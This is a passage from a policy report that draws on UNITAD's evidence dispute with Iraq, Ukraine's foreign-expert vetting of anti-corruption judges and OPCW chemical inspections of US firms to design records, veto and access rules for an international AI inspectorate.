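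If a request passed, the team normally sent certified copies. It asked recipients to return any originals and to promise not to pass the material to another country. It also had to tell Iraq whenever it shared evidence abroad.

The tests were the same for every country, but they mostly restricted Iraq, where the crimes had happened. European courts could pass them easily, whereas Iraq has the death penalty, and its courts have sentenced hundreds of Islamic State suspects to death or life imprisonment. Human rights organisations say that some confessions came from torture, which Iraq denies.

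### The missing law and the quarrel over evidence

Iraq's penal code does not include genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Its courts usually convict Islamic State suspects of belonging to a terrorist organisation, which requires no finding about whom they killed or enslaved. UNITAD mainly produced reports showing how particular attacks amounted to international crimes, so Iraqi judges had little use for them.

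The team was supposed to help Iraq write the missing law, and a joint working group began drafting it in March 2023. Parliament had still not passed one by September 2025, when the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre published its review. Razaw Salihy, Amnesty International's Iraq researcher, suggested to Reuters that this was because the governing coalition included armed groups, and victims could use the same law against them and the security forces (Azhari, 2024, *UN mission probing Islamic State crimes forced to shut in Iraq*). That is plausible, though nobody can show that it was the deciding reason. A law that defined the crimes and excluded the death penalty would have removed two of the obstacles to sharing evidence.

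By May 2024, twenty countries had sent the team 246 requests, and it had supported 18 indictments and 15 convictions abroad. Iraq had received reports on Islamic State's finances and chemical weapons, lists of victims and maps of a mass grave site, but nothing tailored to the prosecution of a particular suspect there. At the Security Council in December 2023, Iraq's representative said that the country had received no evidence it could use in criminal proceedings.

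The Iraqi government had already written to the Council in September 2023. In the letter, circulated as Al-Fatlawi's *Letter dated 5 September 2023* (2023), Foreign Minister Fuad Hussein asked that the team continue for one final year and hand over, by the end of that year, all the evidence it had obtained in Iraq, including witness testimony. He also asked it to stop sharing evidence with other countries and to disclose what it had already shared.

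The UN Security Council gave Iraq the closing date it wanted but not the team's whole archive. *Resolution 2697* (2023) extended the mandate until 17 September 2024 "only". It merely took note of Iraq's request for the evidence and repeated that sharing had to follow the terms of reference. The team could still help foreign prosecutors, but Iraq had to approve how it did so.

People close to the mission disagree about whether it could have survived. An adviser to Iraq's prime minister told Reuters that the team had not responded to repeated requests for evidence. Six people told Reuters that Ritscher's leadership had neglected the politics of working with Iraqi officials, while a UNITAD spokesperson pointed to joint case files and the exhumation of mass graves. His successor, Ana Peyró Llopis, spoke of "misunderstandings" in an AFP interview, *Under pressure, UN winds down 'unique' Iraq probe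 into IS crimes*. She said the Iraqis had the impression that the team cooperated more with foreign states than with them.

Judging by the numbers, that impression was fair. But the team could not have given Iraq what it wanted without breaking the UN's rules and its own promises to witnesses. Better diplomacy might have extended the team's stay by a year or two. The government also asked the UN's political mission to leave by the end of 2025, which suggests that it wanted fewer foreign officials in the country regardless of what UNITAD did.

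### Dividing the archive

Under the terms of reference, the UN and Iraq would agree on custody of the evidence "upon conclusion" of the mandate. This let the negotiators avoid a difficult argument in 2018, but it left the team with a year to settle what would happen to millions of files.

Ritscher warned in March 2024 that this was not enough time. Staff had to check each sensitive item for consent and black out names, and he could not guarantee they would finish. About 1,600 seized phones were awaiting analysis, and the team expected to assess 50 to 100 of them. It was also working on 67 foreign requests, and any still open at closure would lapse. Iraq named 17 specialists to take over, but the team could not give them the software it used to manage the evidence, so Iraq had to buy or build its own.

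The final division of the material depended largely on its source. According to UNITAD (2024), the team returned the records Iraqi authorities had supplied, first unaltered and then, in August, in a version it had sorted and tagged for searching. It also gave Iraq open-source material and planned to deliver at least 19 reports in all, supported by interviews. It cited the witnesses' consent to explain this and did not mention the death penalty, so it is unclear how the rule on the death penalty applied.

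On 28 August 2024 the team delivered its complete archive to the UN Secretariat, including a copy of everything it had given to Iraq. The UN alone kept the remaining interviews, investigators' notes and much of the material from foreign governments and human rights groups. The archive totalled 52.62 terabytes, with a good deal of material counted twice because it was stored in both raw and processed versions.

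The arrangement mostly protected people who had spoken in confidence. Some Yazidi survivors had named perpetrators with close ties to the Iraqi government and feared for their safety if Baghdad saw their interviews. UNITAD did give the government some interviews, although the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre says that victims' testimonies will not go to it. But UNITAD seems to have respected the wishes of witnesses who refused consent. Other survivors were dismayed that their statements might not be used. One asked a campaigner what would now happen to the statement for which she had relived her suffering.

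### The archive in New York

In January 2024 the Secretary-General warned the Council that the Secretariat lacked the staff and systems to run a searchable archive of digital evidence to criminal law standards. If the files went into ordinary UN storage, courts would probably never be able to use them. He recommended a special repository and offered to submit a budget for it. When the team closed, Peyró Llopis said there was still no legal framework for passing information to a state that asked, and called this "a political question".

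The problem has persisted. In February 2026 the Coalition for Just Reparations' *Joint Statement* (2026), signed by organisations working with survivors, still called for an improved archive that could answer judicial requests. In April, Alain Werner wrote in *The UN does not deliver justice itself* that the data was in New York with no working search tool, after the UN had spent nearly $150 million on the team. Werner is not neutral, since he directs Civitas Maxima, a group that wants victims' lawyers to have access, but his account fits the Secretary-General's warning.

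It is hard to judge from outside even how well the team's data was protected. The UN's internal auditors, OIOS, examined the systems that protected the evidence and made nine important recommendations in *Audit of information and communications technology systems* (2024). The audit is confidential, and its public listing shows none of the recommendations as implemented, though the listing may be out of date.

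The evidence could matter a great deal now that Iraq plans to try thousands of suspected members of Islamic State. Early in 2026 it took in nearly 5,700 men and boys who had been held in Syria. *Iraq to put thousands of ISIS suspects transferred from Syria on trial* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that by September Iraq had finished interrogating them, and six faced charges over crimes against Yazidis. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq* (2026) warns that the adults risk unfair trials followed by execution. Under the UN's policy, a better search tool would not make the New York files available for such trials, so it would mainly help courts abroad. Yazidi survivors were testifying in November at a "truth commission" in Berlin, according to AFP's *'I cannot forget'* (2026).

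### Who keeps the records when the inspectors leave

An AI inspectorate would have to decide before its first visit who keeps its records, where they stay and who may use them after it closes. Iraq and the UN left the question of who would keep the evidence until the end, when the government wanted the team out and the team had a fixed deadline. A host state and an inspectorate that had fallen out would find it even harder to agree, because the files might contain evidence against the host or its most valuable company.

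Dividing records by origin would be a sensible start, but the Iraqi arrangement also let the UN keep copies of what it returned. A developer would object to that, because training logs have a commercial value that court files lack. If inspectors only read the logs on the company's systems, they would have nothing to return, but they would also have no proof once the company closed their accounts. As a compromise, the company could keep the files and the inspectorate could keep a digital fingerprint of each, a short code computed from the file's contents. An altered file would no longer match its fingerprint, but the company could still delete everything.

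Where the records are stored matters less than whether anyone can use them. The New York archive still needs software, trained staff and a budget, and the UN arranged none of these in advance. An AI inspectorate's files would go out of date faster than evidence of a massacre, which can be prosecuted at any time, so a few years without a search tool could make the files worthless.

The hardest question is how the records may be used, because the host and the other parties want different things from them. Iraq resented that evidence collected on its territory led to convictions in Europe while its own judges waited. Washington would react far more strongly if records from an American laboratory were used to support Chinese sanctions. An agreement could allow the records to be used only to check compliance, much as the UN allowed its evidence to be used only in fair trials without the death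 penalty. The host would have to accept that limit openly at the start, because Iraq's acceptance of a vague reference to UN policy did not prevent the dispute.

An engineer who tells an inspector about a hidden training run is in a similar position to a Yazidi witness who names an official's friend. UNITAD asked its witnesses which courts could see their statements, but nobody could tell them who would hold the statements after the team left. An inspectorate's records clause would have to settle that question for employees too, before inspectors interviewed anyone.

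## Ukraine: foreign experts in choosing anti-corruption judges

Ukraine's foreign experts screen candidates for the High Anti-Corruption Court, and for several other posts, before Ukrainian authorities appoint them. They do not collect evidence or try cases, so their role is much more limited than that of the foreign investigators whose evidence Iraq and the UN quarrelled over. But their screening can determine which judges try a minister.

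The anti-corruption court completes a system that Ukraine built after the revolution of 2013–14. Detectives of the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigate senior officials, the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) brings the charges, and the court has heard the cases since September 2019. Its founders kept it separate from the existing judiciary because that judiciary was prone to corruption (Klein, Popova and colleagues, 2026, *Fight Against Corruption. The Broader Picture*). A new court staffed with the old judges would have changed little, so the founders worried most about recruitment.

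### How four votes can stop a candidate

An ordinary statute, the Law on the High Anti-Corruption Court of 7 June 2018, created the Public Council of International Experts, a panel of six foreigners. The panel assists the High Qualification Commission of Judges (HQCJ), the Ukrainian body that runs judicial competitions. International organisations, including the Council of Europe and the European Union, nominate the experts, and the HQCJ chooses among them. For the first panel, it picked four judges and two prosecutors from 12 nominees, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *HQCJ Selects Public Council of International Experts for Selection of Anti-Corruption Judges*.

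If the experts doubt a candidate's integrity, they ask the HQCJ for a special joint sitting. To stay in the competition, the candidate then needs the votes of a majority of everyone in the sitting, including at least three of the foreign experts (Agency for Legislative Initiatives, *Decisions of Selection Commissions with the Participation of International Experts*, 2026). When all sixteen HQCJ seats are filled, the HQCJ members and the six experts could cast 22 votes, so a majority would be 12.

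| Ukrainian votes in favour (of 16) | Foreign votes in favour (of 6) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 18 | Candidate is out |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | Candidate stays |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | Candidate is out |

Four foreign experts, fewer than a fifth of the voters, can therefore reject a candidate whom every Ukrainian member supports, but they cannot force anyone onto the court, because even a candidate with all six foreign votes needs six Ukrainian ones. Cambodia's court also required a minimum number of foreign votes, but there a deadlocked investigation continued and then depended on officials who opposed it. In Ukraine a deadlock ends the candidacy without further action by anyone.

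The experts also don't have to prove wrongdoing. Reasonable doubts about a candidate's moral character or assets can be enough, according to *The results of the High Anti-Corruption Court's formation were summarized in Warsaw*, published by EUACI, an EU-funded anti-corruption programme.

### Whom the experts removed

The first panel vetoed about a third of the candidates who passed the written tests. Of 342 applicants, 113 passed. By 11 January 2019 the experts had questioned the integrity of 47 of them, including 35 judges, according to *Political Points for 7–14 January 2019* (2019) by CPLR, a Kyiv think tank. They took 49 candidates to joint sittings, and seven got through (TI Ukraine's *42 Candidates Total Eliminated from HACC Competition*). The panel vetoed 39 of the rest and three withdrew, which left 71 in the competition (Ukrainian News Agency's *Public Council of International Experts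 Vetoes 39 of 113 Candidates*). Those it blocked included candidates with unexplained wealth and "Maidan judges", who had ruled against protesters during the revolution. Ukraine chose 38 judges that April.

The vetoes clearly changed who could join the court, but it is harder to show that they produced better judges. The court convicted 76 people in the first half of 2026, according to Klein and colleagues, but nobody can know how the rejected candidates would have handled those cases. One comparison favours the panel, though it rests on a single judge. Vsevolod Kniazev, a former president of the Supreme Court whom the anti-corruption bureau detained, had passed a 2017 competition that had no foreign veto.

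A second competition, for 25 vacancies, opened in November 2023 with a new panel. The Public Council of International Experts' *PCIE Minutes №3* (2026) record that in February 2026 the experts asked for a joint sitting on a list of candidates headed by Viktor Antypenko. The HQCJ announced another joint sitting for March, on candidates including Ihor Chaikin (HQCJ's *Announcement of a Special Joint Session of the Commission* (2026)). Both men became judges in August, so candidates can still be appointed after the experts raise doubts about them.

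### The same method for other posts

Ukraine has since used foreign experts to help select members of the judiciary's governing bodies, judges of the Constitutional Court, the head of the anti-corruption bureau and the chief anti-corruption prosecutor. A study by the Agency for Legislative Initiatives, a Kyiv research group, covered 27 competitions between January 2022 and November 2025. Yakusha's *Вето на доброчесність* (2026) describes the study and reports that 27 foreign experts and 19 Ukrainians took part in the selections, with the United States and Lithuania providing the most foreign experts.

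The voting rules vary. The Ethics Council, which screens candidates for the High Council of Justice, has three Ukrainian and three foreign members. A decision needs four votes, including at least two from foreign members, so a candidate supported by all three Ukrainians and only one foreign member fails.

When a panel is evenly split, each side can block the other. In *How a draft law risks putting Ukraine's Constitutional Court*, Zhernakov objected that no candidate for the court could pass the selection panel without votes from political appointees, and that a draft law would have required two such votes. Parliament later gave the foreign members a casting vote.

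Foreign members have also made poor choices. In 2022 the panel screening candidates for the High Council of Justice rejected Larysa Golnyk, a judge known as a whistleblower, and approved several tainted candidates, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Constitutional Court reform*. It also banned broadcasts of its interviews, citing security risks from the Russian invasion. Ukraine's main anti-corruption watchdogs said the panel had undermined trust in the process. Foreign members may be free of local loyalties, but they depend on others for information about the candidates.

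Governments can interfere with a panel by controlling its membership. In February 2022, Ukraine's cabinet approved the commission that would choose the director of the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), but it let the foreign expert Drago Kos join only if he left the commission choosing the chief anti-corruption prosecutor. TI Ukraine objected in *Cabinet of Ministers Disrupts Competition for Election of NABU Director Again* that the law contained no such rule and that the condition endangered both competitions.

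An AI agreement could borrow the screening method. A government that would never let foreign experts read a developer's logs might let them veto national inspectors who held shares in the company or were waiting for a job there. That would help reduce bias, but the foreign experts would still have to take the inspectors' findings on trust.

### The objection about sovereignty

Politicians objected to the foreign experts' role before the court existed. In February 2018 the president's representative in parliament, Iryna Lutsenko, said that foreign experts could not fully select a Ukrainian court, adding, "We are a sovereign state" (Kyiv Post's *Iryna Lutsenko*).

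In July 2020, 49 members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the whole statute. They devoted much of their petition to arguing that the anti-corruption court was a "special court", which the constitution forbids. They also called the foreign panel's decisive role an encroachment on sovereignty, according to the Constitutional Court of Ukraine (2020). The judges heard the case in public on 6 October and then withdrew to decide it, but no ruling against the statute followed and the anti-corruption court kept working. Three weeks after the hearing, however, the Constitutional Court struck down much of the system for checking officials' asset declarations, so there had been a real risk that it would strike down this statute too.

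In December 2024, 56 members of parliament filed a broader petition challenging the role of foreigners in forming many state bodies. The Constitutional Court of Ukraine's *The constitutional petition of 56 People's Deputies of Ukraine was lodged* (2024) lists it as pending.

That petition, *Конституційне подання щодо відповідності Конституції України* (2024), states the objection in its strongest form. The constitution makes the Ukrainian people the only source of power and gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs. Foreigners are not part of that people, so parliament cannot give them a share in forming state bodies. They may advise, but national bodies must make the final decisions. The petition adds that a nation defending itself in a war has shown that it can govern itself. It also cites the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law,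 which warned in 2020 that bodies with foreign members should be transitional because a permanent system could raise questions of constitutional sovereignty.

Defenders of the panel can point out that Ukraine's parliament created it, a Ukrainian commission chooses its members, and the president appoints the judges, who are all Ukrainians applying Ukrainian law. TI Ukraine's *On the Constitutionality of the High Anti-Corruption Court* answers the "special court" argument by noting that the Supreme Court can review the anti-corruption court's judgments, as it does those of other courts. This is a good defence of a temporary panel, but it becomes weaker each time parliament extends the arrangement.

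In cases brought by rejected candidates, the Supreme Court held that selection commissions only assist the appointing body and do not make final decisions, so candidates can generally challenge only the appointing body's decision. The Constitutional Court panel is the exception, because a statute allows some challenges to it. The doctrine helps answer the sovereignty objection, since a body that only assists takes no power from the state. But a vetoed candidate never reaches the appointing body, so the veto is final and no court can hear a complaint. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives recommends letting such candidates sue over procedural errors and reconsidering the foreigners' casting vote in future.

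### Loans and accession as protection

Since the panel rests on an ordinary statute, parliament could abolish it by a simple majority, but the risk of losing International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans has protected it. In 2018 the IMF was withholding loans until Ukraine created a credible court, and it objected to the president's draft, which would have let the Ukrainian commission overrule the experts. Four months after Lutsenko's remark, parliament gave the experts a binding vote. It later extended the panel's term until the end of the second competition, in line with Ukraine's agreements with the IMF, according to UNN's *The Council extended the term of office of the Public Council*.

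The European Union added its own conditions when Ukraine sought membership. The first of its seven recommendations in June 2022 was to screen Constitutional Court candidates for integrity and competence. Kuzmenko, a judge and deputy member of the resulting panel, explains in *Lex specialis як тест на правову визначеність* (2026) that three members nominated from abroad serve alongside three Ukrainians for a six-year transitional period, and that no decision is valid without foreign votes.

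These conditions work only where the lenders insist on them. Foreign experts had only a temporary role in choosing members of the HQCJ, and in July 2025 Ukraine began forming a new selection commission without them, according to the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Selection Commission Without International Experts*. The European Commission has since urged Ukraine to keep involving foreign experts.

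### Nine days in July 2025

On 21 July 2025, security services searched the homes of anti-corruption detectives. The next day, the same day the new selection commission was announced, parliament passed Law No. 4555, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it that evening. The law let the prosecutor general, a political appointee, take over the bureau's files, instruct its detectives and move its cases to other agencies. Zelensky said the bureau had to be cleared of Russian influence.

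The law did not affect the judges whom foreign experts had screened, but it could still limit their work, because a court can try only the cases that prosecutors bring. Screening controls who enters an institution, but it does not stop a government from cutting off the institution's work later.

Crowds protested in Kyiv and other cities that night, which was rare in wartime. EU leaders demanded explanations. The European Commission later wrote that the law had removed important safeguards and "would have severely weakened Ukraine's anti-corruption framework" (reprinted by bpb, Germany's civic education agency). On 24 July Zelensky proposed a bill to restore the two bodies' independence. On 25 July the Commission said it would withhold about €1.5 billion of a €4.5 billion payment. It attributed this to earlier missed reforms, including the slow appointment of anti-corruption judges, and not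 to the new law. Parliament passed the restoring bill on 31 July by 331 votes to none.

The protests and the foreign pressure happened at the same time, so their effects are impossible to separate. The Commission credited both. Guatemalans had also protested for their commission in 2017 and 2018, when American support was fading, but they lost it. Ukraine's government needed European money to fight a war, and its voters wanted to join the EU, so a dispute with Brussels also put the government at odds with its own voters. The reversal was also easy, since it only restored the previous law.

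In November 2025 the bureau revealed Operation Midas, a corruption case whose main suspects included Timur Mindich, a businessman close to the president. The bureau's investigations have since reached Andriy Yermak, the former head of the president's office. If the July law had not been reversed, the prosecutor general could have taken those files from the bureau. That doesn't prove that parliament passed the law to protect anyone in particular.

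### What the conditions have achieved since

The EU punished Ukraine only lightly for the growing pressure on its anti-corruption bodies. The EU's November 2025 report said this pressure cast doubt on Ukraine's commitment (EUACI's *The European Commission*), but it rated the country better than in any of the previous three years, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine warned but not punished* (2025).

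The pressure continued. A coalition of watchdogs found that the court had issued more verdicts in 2025, but that the bureau's staff had faced suspension, criminal charges, detention and bugging (Katola 2026, *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition*). A European Parliament report of June 2026 called the independence of the bureau and the specialised prosecutor "a core prerequisite" for accession, according to the parliament's research service (EPRS 2026).

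Conditions took much longer to get judges appointed than to reverse the July law. The High Council of Justice approved 16 of the 19 winners of the second competition (TI Ukraine's *HCJ Approves 16 of 19 HACC Competition Winners*), and Zelensky appointed them on 21 August 2026, nearly three years after the competition opened. Ukraine was more than a year late on the target in its EU-funded reform plan, according to Expert-Center's *Зеленський призначив 16 суддів ВАКС та його Апеляційної палати* (2026). An EU payment of €250–300 million depended on the appointments (*Назначение судей ВАКС открывает путь к получению 300 млн евро от ЕС*). Nine of the 25 posts remained unfilled.

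The Constitutional Court is in a worse position. Foreign experts can keep bad candidates off a court but cannot make politicians appoint good ones. Ukraine and the EU agreed a ten-point plan in December 2025 that included filling the court's vacancies, but five months later nobody had been appointed and only 13 of its 18 seats were filled, according to the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Constitutional Court of Ukraine* (2026). In November Главком's *Конституційний Суд України* (2026) warned that the court could lose its quorum.

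Ukraine's partners also have reasons not to press too hard. On 4 November 2026 the European Commission accepted Kyiv's aim of finishing accession talks by 2028, on condition that parliament pass the reforms it keeps delaying (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine aims to finish EU talks by 2028*). The Commission had removed a reference to slowing reforms from the same enlargement package (Stepanenko, *Єврокомісія вилучила з Пакету розширення згадку про сповільнення реформ в Україні*). The EU wants Ukraine as a member for strategic reasons, and Ukrainian governments know it.

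The United States and China don't borrow from the IMF and aren't applying to join a body like the EU. Another incentive would have to replace the loan, most plausibly access to each other's AI developers, which either country would lose if it expelled the other's inspectors. Like the threat of losing EU money, the threat of losing that access would probably work better against open expulsion than against a host that kept promising inspectors their accounts and then delaying them.

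## Chemical weapons inspectors in United States companies

The United States has let international inspectors into private companies since 2000, although it did not need a loan and was not applying to join an international organization. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks that the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention comply with its ban on such weapons. The OPCW is not a hybrid body, but its inspectors enter private companies under the law of a great power that could refuse them entry.

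The United States accepted the inspections partly because every other member had to accept them too. American chemical companies also backed the treaty. They had advised the negotiators on how to inspect a plant without exposing its secrets, and the Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued detailed rules the next year. The first inspection of an American plant followed in May 2000, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A three-year delay would do much more harm to an AI treaty.

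### One inspection, from declaration to report

The Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains substances that could help someone make a weapon but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains weapon-related substances that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors can also visit plants that produce more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

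Thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and to make mustard gas, is a Schedule 2 chemical. A company whose factory uses more than a tonne a year must declare the quantity to BIS, along with its plans for the following year. Above ten tonnes, the factory becomes open to inspection. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, part of the federal regulations, sets out the inspection procedure.

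The OPCW has to announce the inspection at least 48 hours before its team reaches the plant. The State Department, the US national authority under the 1998 act, then has six hours to write to the owner. BIS asks the company whether it consents and offers to send staff in advance, free of charge, to help it prepare. The company has four hours to answer, and the act lets it refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it refuses, BIS asks a federal judge for a warrant.

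A host team led by BIS escorts the inspectors throughout the visit, and the act requires an FBI agent to accompany them. It also bars the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from sending anyone, presumably so that companies need not fear fines for violations unrelated to weapons.

The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They then look at the storage areas, feed lines, reaction vessels, control equipment and waste treatment. They may take photographs, interview staff and visit other parts of the site if something is unclear. The host team also gives them the company's records, which must go back at least to the start of the previous calendar year, and they compare these with the declaration. The inspectors have 96 hours, or 24 at a Schedule 3 plant, unless the two teams agree on more time.

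Both sides spend much of their effort on managed access, inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Under the Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a random selection of buildings. For routine visits, a facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW can settle beforehand which areas, computers and records are open to inspectors. The act also excludes financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the Convention requires access to them.

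When the company and the inspectors disagree about a request, the leader of the host team decides whether it is reasonable. That official is hardly neutral, since BIS says it aims to protect business secrets as far as the law permits while demonstrating compliance. The arrangement reassures companies, but it lets an American official decide how much foreign inspectors see of an American plant.

Inspectors can also ask for a sample. The owner decides whether company staff or the inspectors take it, and the analysis is normally limited to scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. Inspectors can therefore check whether an ink factory is making mustard gas without learning how it makes its ink.

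Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their written preliminary findings with the host team and the company. The company cannot edit the findings, but the host team's leader considers the company's views before commenting officially. When the OPCW's final report arrives, BIS gives the company at least seven working days to comment on it.

If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the US government, which has given up its usual immunity from such claims. The company first has to present enough evidence to support its claim, and the government must then disprove it. The act requires the government to recover any money it pays out. It also imposes sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector responsible, and can bar the inspector, their spouse and any minor children from the country.

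BIS (2008) marked its hundredth industry inspection by announcing that no company had reported a loss of confidential information. This is a good record, but the agency that reported it also ran the inspections, and a company might never learn that a competitor had obtained its process from an inspector.

### What Congress held back in 1998

The act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibits sending samples from American inspections to laboratories abroad. The Convention contains neither restriction. The Congressional Research Service (2002) explains that the Judiciary Committee added both to protect national security and commercial secrets. Supporters of the Convention hoped to change these provisions before the final vote, but Congress included the bill unamended in a large spending law.

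The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998), still in force in January 2026, lets the president refuse "a request to inspect any facility" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. It does not require any proof. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) described this power as a way to ban challenge inspections, but a president could also use it to stop a routine visit to the ink factory.

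The Convention gives its members no such right. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. An American refusal would therefore be legal at home but breach the treaty, much as Kosovo's law on its special court would. The Convention's supporters warned in 1998 that other countries might copy the American provisions and weaken it.

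The ban on sending samples abroad would matter most in a dispute. Inspectors can analyse a sample on the spot with their own equipment, but the OPCW relies on outside laboratories for contested cases. In 2024 Ukraine gave OPCW experts a grenade shell and soil from a trench. Two laboratories tested the samples independently, and both found the riot control agent CS, according to OPCW (2025). A sample from an American plant could go only to laboratories inside the United States, so a rival government would have reason to doubt the result.

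The Convention lets a state object to individual inspectors, and the act requires the president, when deciding whether to object, to give great weight to any risk an inspector poses to national security or "economic well-being". No court can review the decision. A president could easily object on those grounds to a Chinese engineer who wanted to read an American AI developer's logs.

### Warrants and the reach of treaties

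Companies can insist on a warrant because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a federal workplace safety inspector into the working area of his shop without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the amendment protects businesses too, but it did not require inspectors to have evidence that he had broken a rule. A judge could issue an administrative warrant if the inspectors had chosen his business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

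The 1998 act turns that ruling into a list of requirements for a warrant. For a routine inspection, an official swears that the Convention is in force, that the plant has to report under it, that the visit stays within the yearly limits, and that the OPCW chose the site by its normal procedure. For Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants, the OPCW selects sites at random by computer, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. If the official's statement covers every point, the judge must promptly issue the warrant, normally without hearing the company. A company that refuses entry can therefore delay a routine inspection a little but cannot expect to prevent it.

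Challenge inspections are harder. Under the rules described in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the United States gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and the inspection can last no more than 84 hours. If the company refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The accusing state's evidence may be secret intelligence that it will not show an American judge. The notice to the company must also include that state's evidence or reasons where appropriate, so the state could reveal what it knows to the suspect.

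A treaty could not remove these protections. A plurality of the Supreme Court concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no international agreement can override the rights in the Constitution, and American courts have followed that view. The Convention's negotiators allowed for this by letting a state take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property when it gives inspectors access. Requiring a warrant is therefore compatible with the treaty, unlike a presidential refusal.

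*Bond v. United States* (2014) raised the separate question of whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the part of the 1998 act that makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon.

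All nine justices ruled in Bond's favour. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover a local assault that a state could prosecute, so they did not have to reconsider *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). That decision had allowed Congress to carry out a treaty using powers it might not otherwise have had. The other three justices thought the act covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent.

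An AI inspection law would probably survive a similar challenge. Frontier developers sell across state lines and around the world, and Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty. The Fourth Amendment would be the greater constraint. The Supreme Court has let inspectors enter without a warrant in only a few closely regulated trades, such as selling liquor or firearms, and AI development is not among them.

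### How often inspectors come

The OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year worldwide until the pandemic and has not yet returned to that level, according to its report for 2024.

| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
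| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |

The OPCW carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan unworkable. The United States had hosted 67 industry inspections by February 2006 and 100 by 2008, an average of about twelve a year. The Convention limits inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants in the United States to a combined 20 a year.

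The OPCW rarely inspects most plants. In 2024 it inspected 39% of the Schedule 1 facilities open to it, 18% of the Schedule 2 sites, and 3% of the rest. At 3% a year, an ordinary organic chemical plant would be inspected about once every thirty years.

The visits mostly turn up problems with paperwork. None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with an uncertainty about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. These results suggest that American companies and their foreign competitors follow the rules, or that companies that break them do so outside declared plants. Routine inspections can't show which is true, because the OPCW chooses its sites from the declarations.

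Trade records often disagree. Exporting and importing states both declare large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the OPCW, which compares their declarations. In 2023, 567 of the 807 shipments above the reporting threshold showed discrepancies. The chip count that AI Frontiers proposes would depend on the same kind of comparison. Far fewer companies make advanced chips than chemicals, but buyers in many countries would still have to report accurately.

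### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections were meant to find what companies and governments do not declare, and they can reach any site. But by the end of 2024, 27 years after the convention took effect, no member had demanded one. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American advocacy group, urged members to "establish a precedent" by using them.

Syria would have been an obvious target for a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a gas cylinder dropped on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". OPCW members relied instead on a fact-finding mission and later on a special team that identified those responsible for attacks. Ukraine has invited the OPCW to make technical assistance visits to its own territory, which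 it can do without demanding access to another country's.

Challenge inspections go unused partly because states have less confrontational methods. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence and could face a retaliatory request, and an inspection that finds nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The Uppsala researchers noted that states hold back when a suspect has a powerful patron, as Syria did in Russia.

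The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) states that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", so its staff cannot act in the members' place. The Director-General repeated the point in March 2026 when discussing reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. An AI inspectorate that copied the Convention would probably have a challenge inspection that looked strong in the treaty text but went unused. The Uppsala plan for automatic triggers is meant to solve this problem.

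### The nuclear exclusion

The United States has a different arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian sites anyway, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance.

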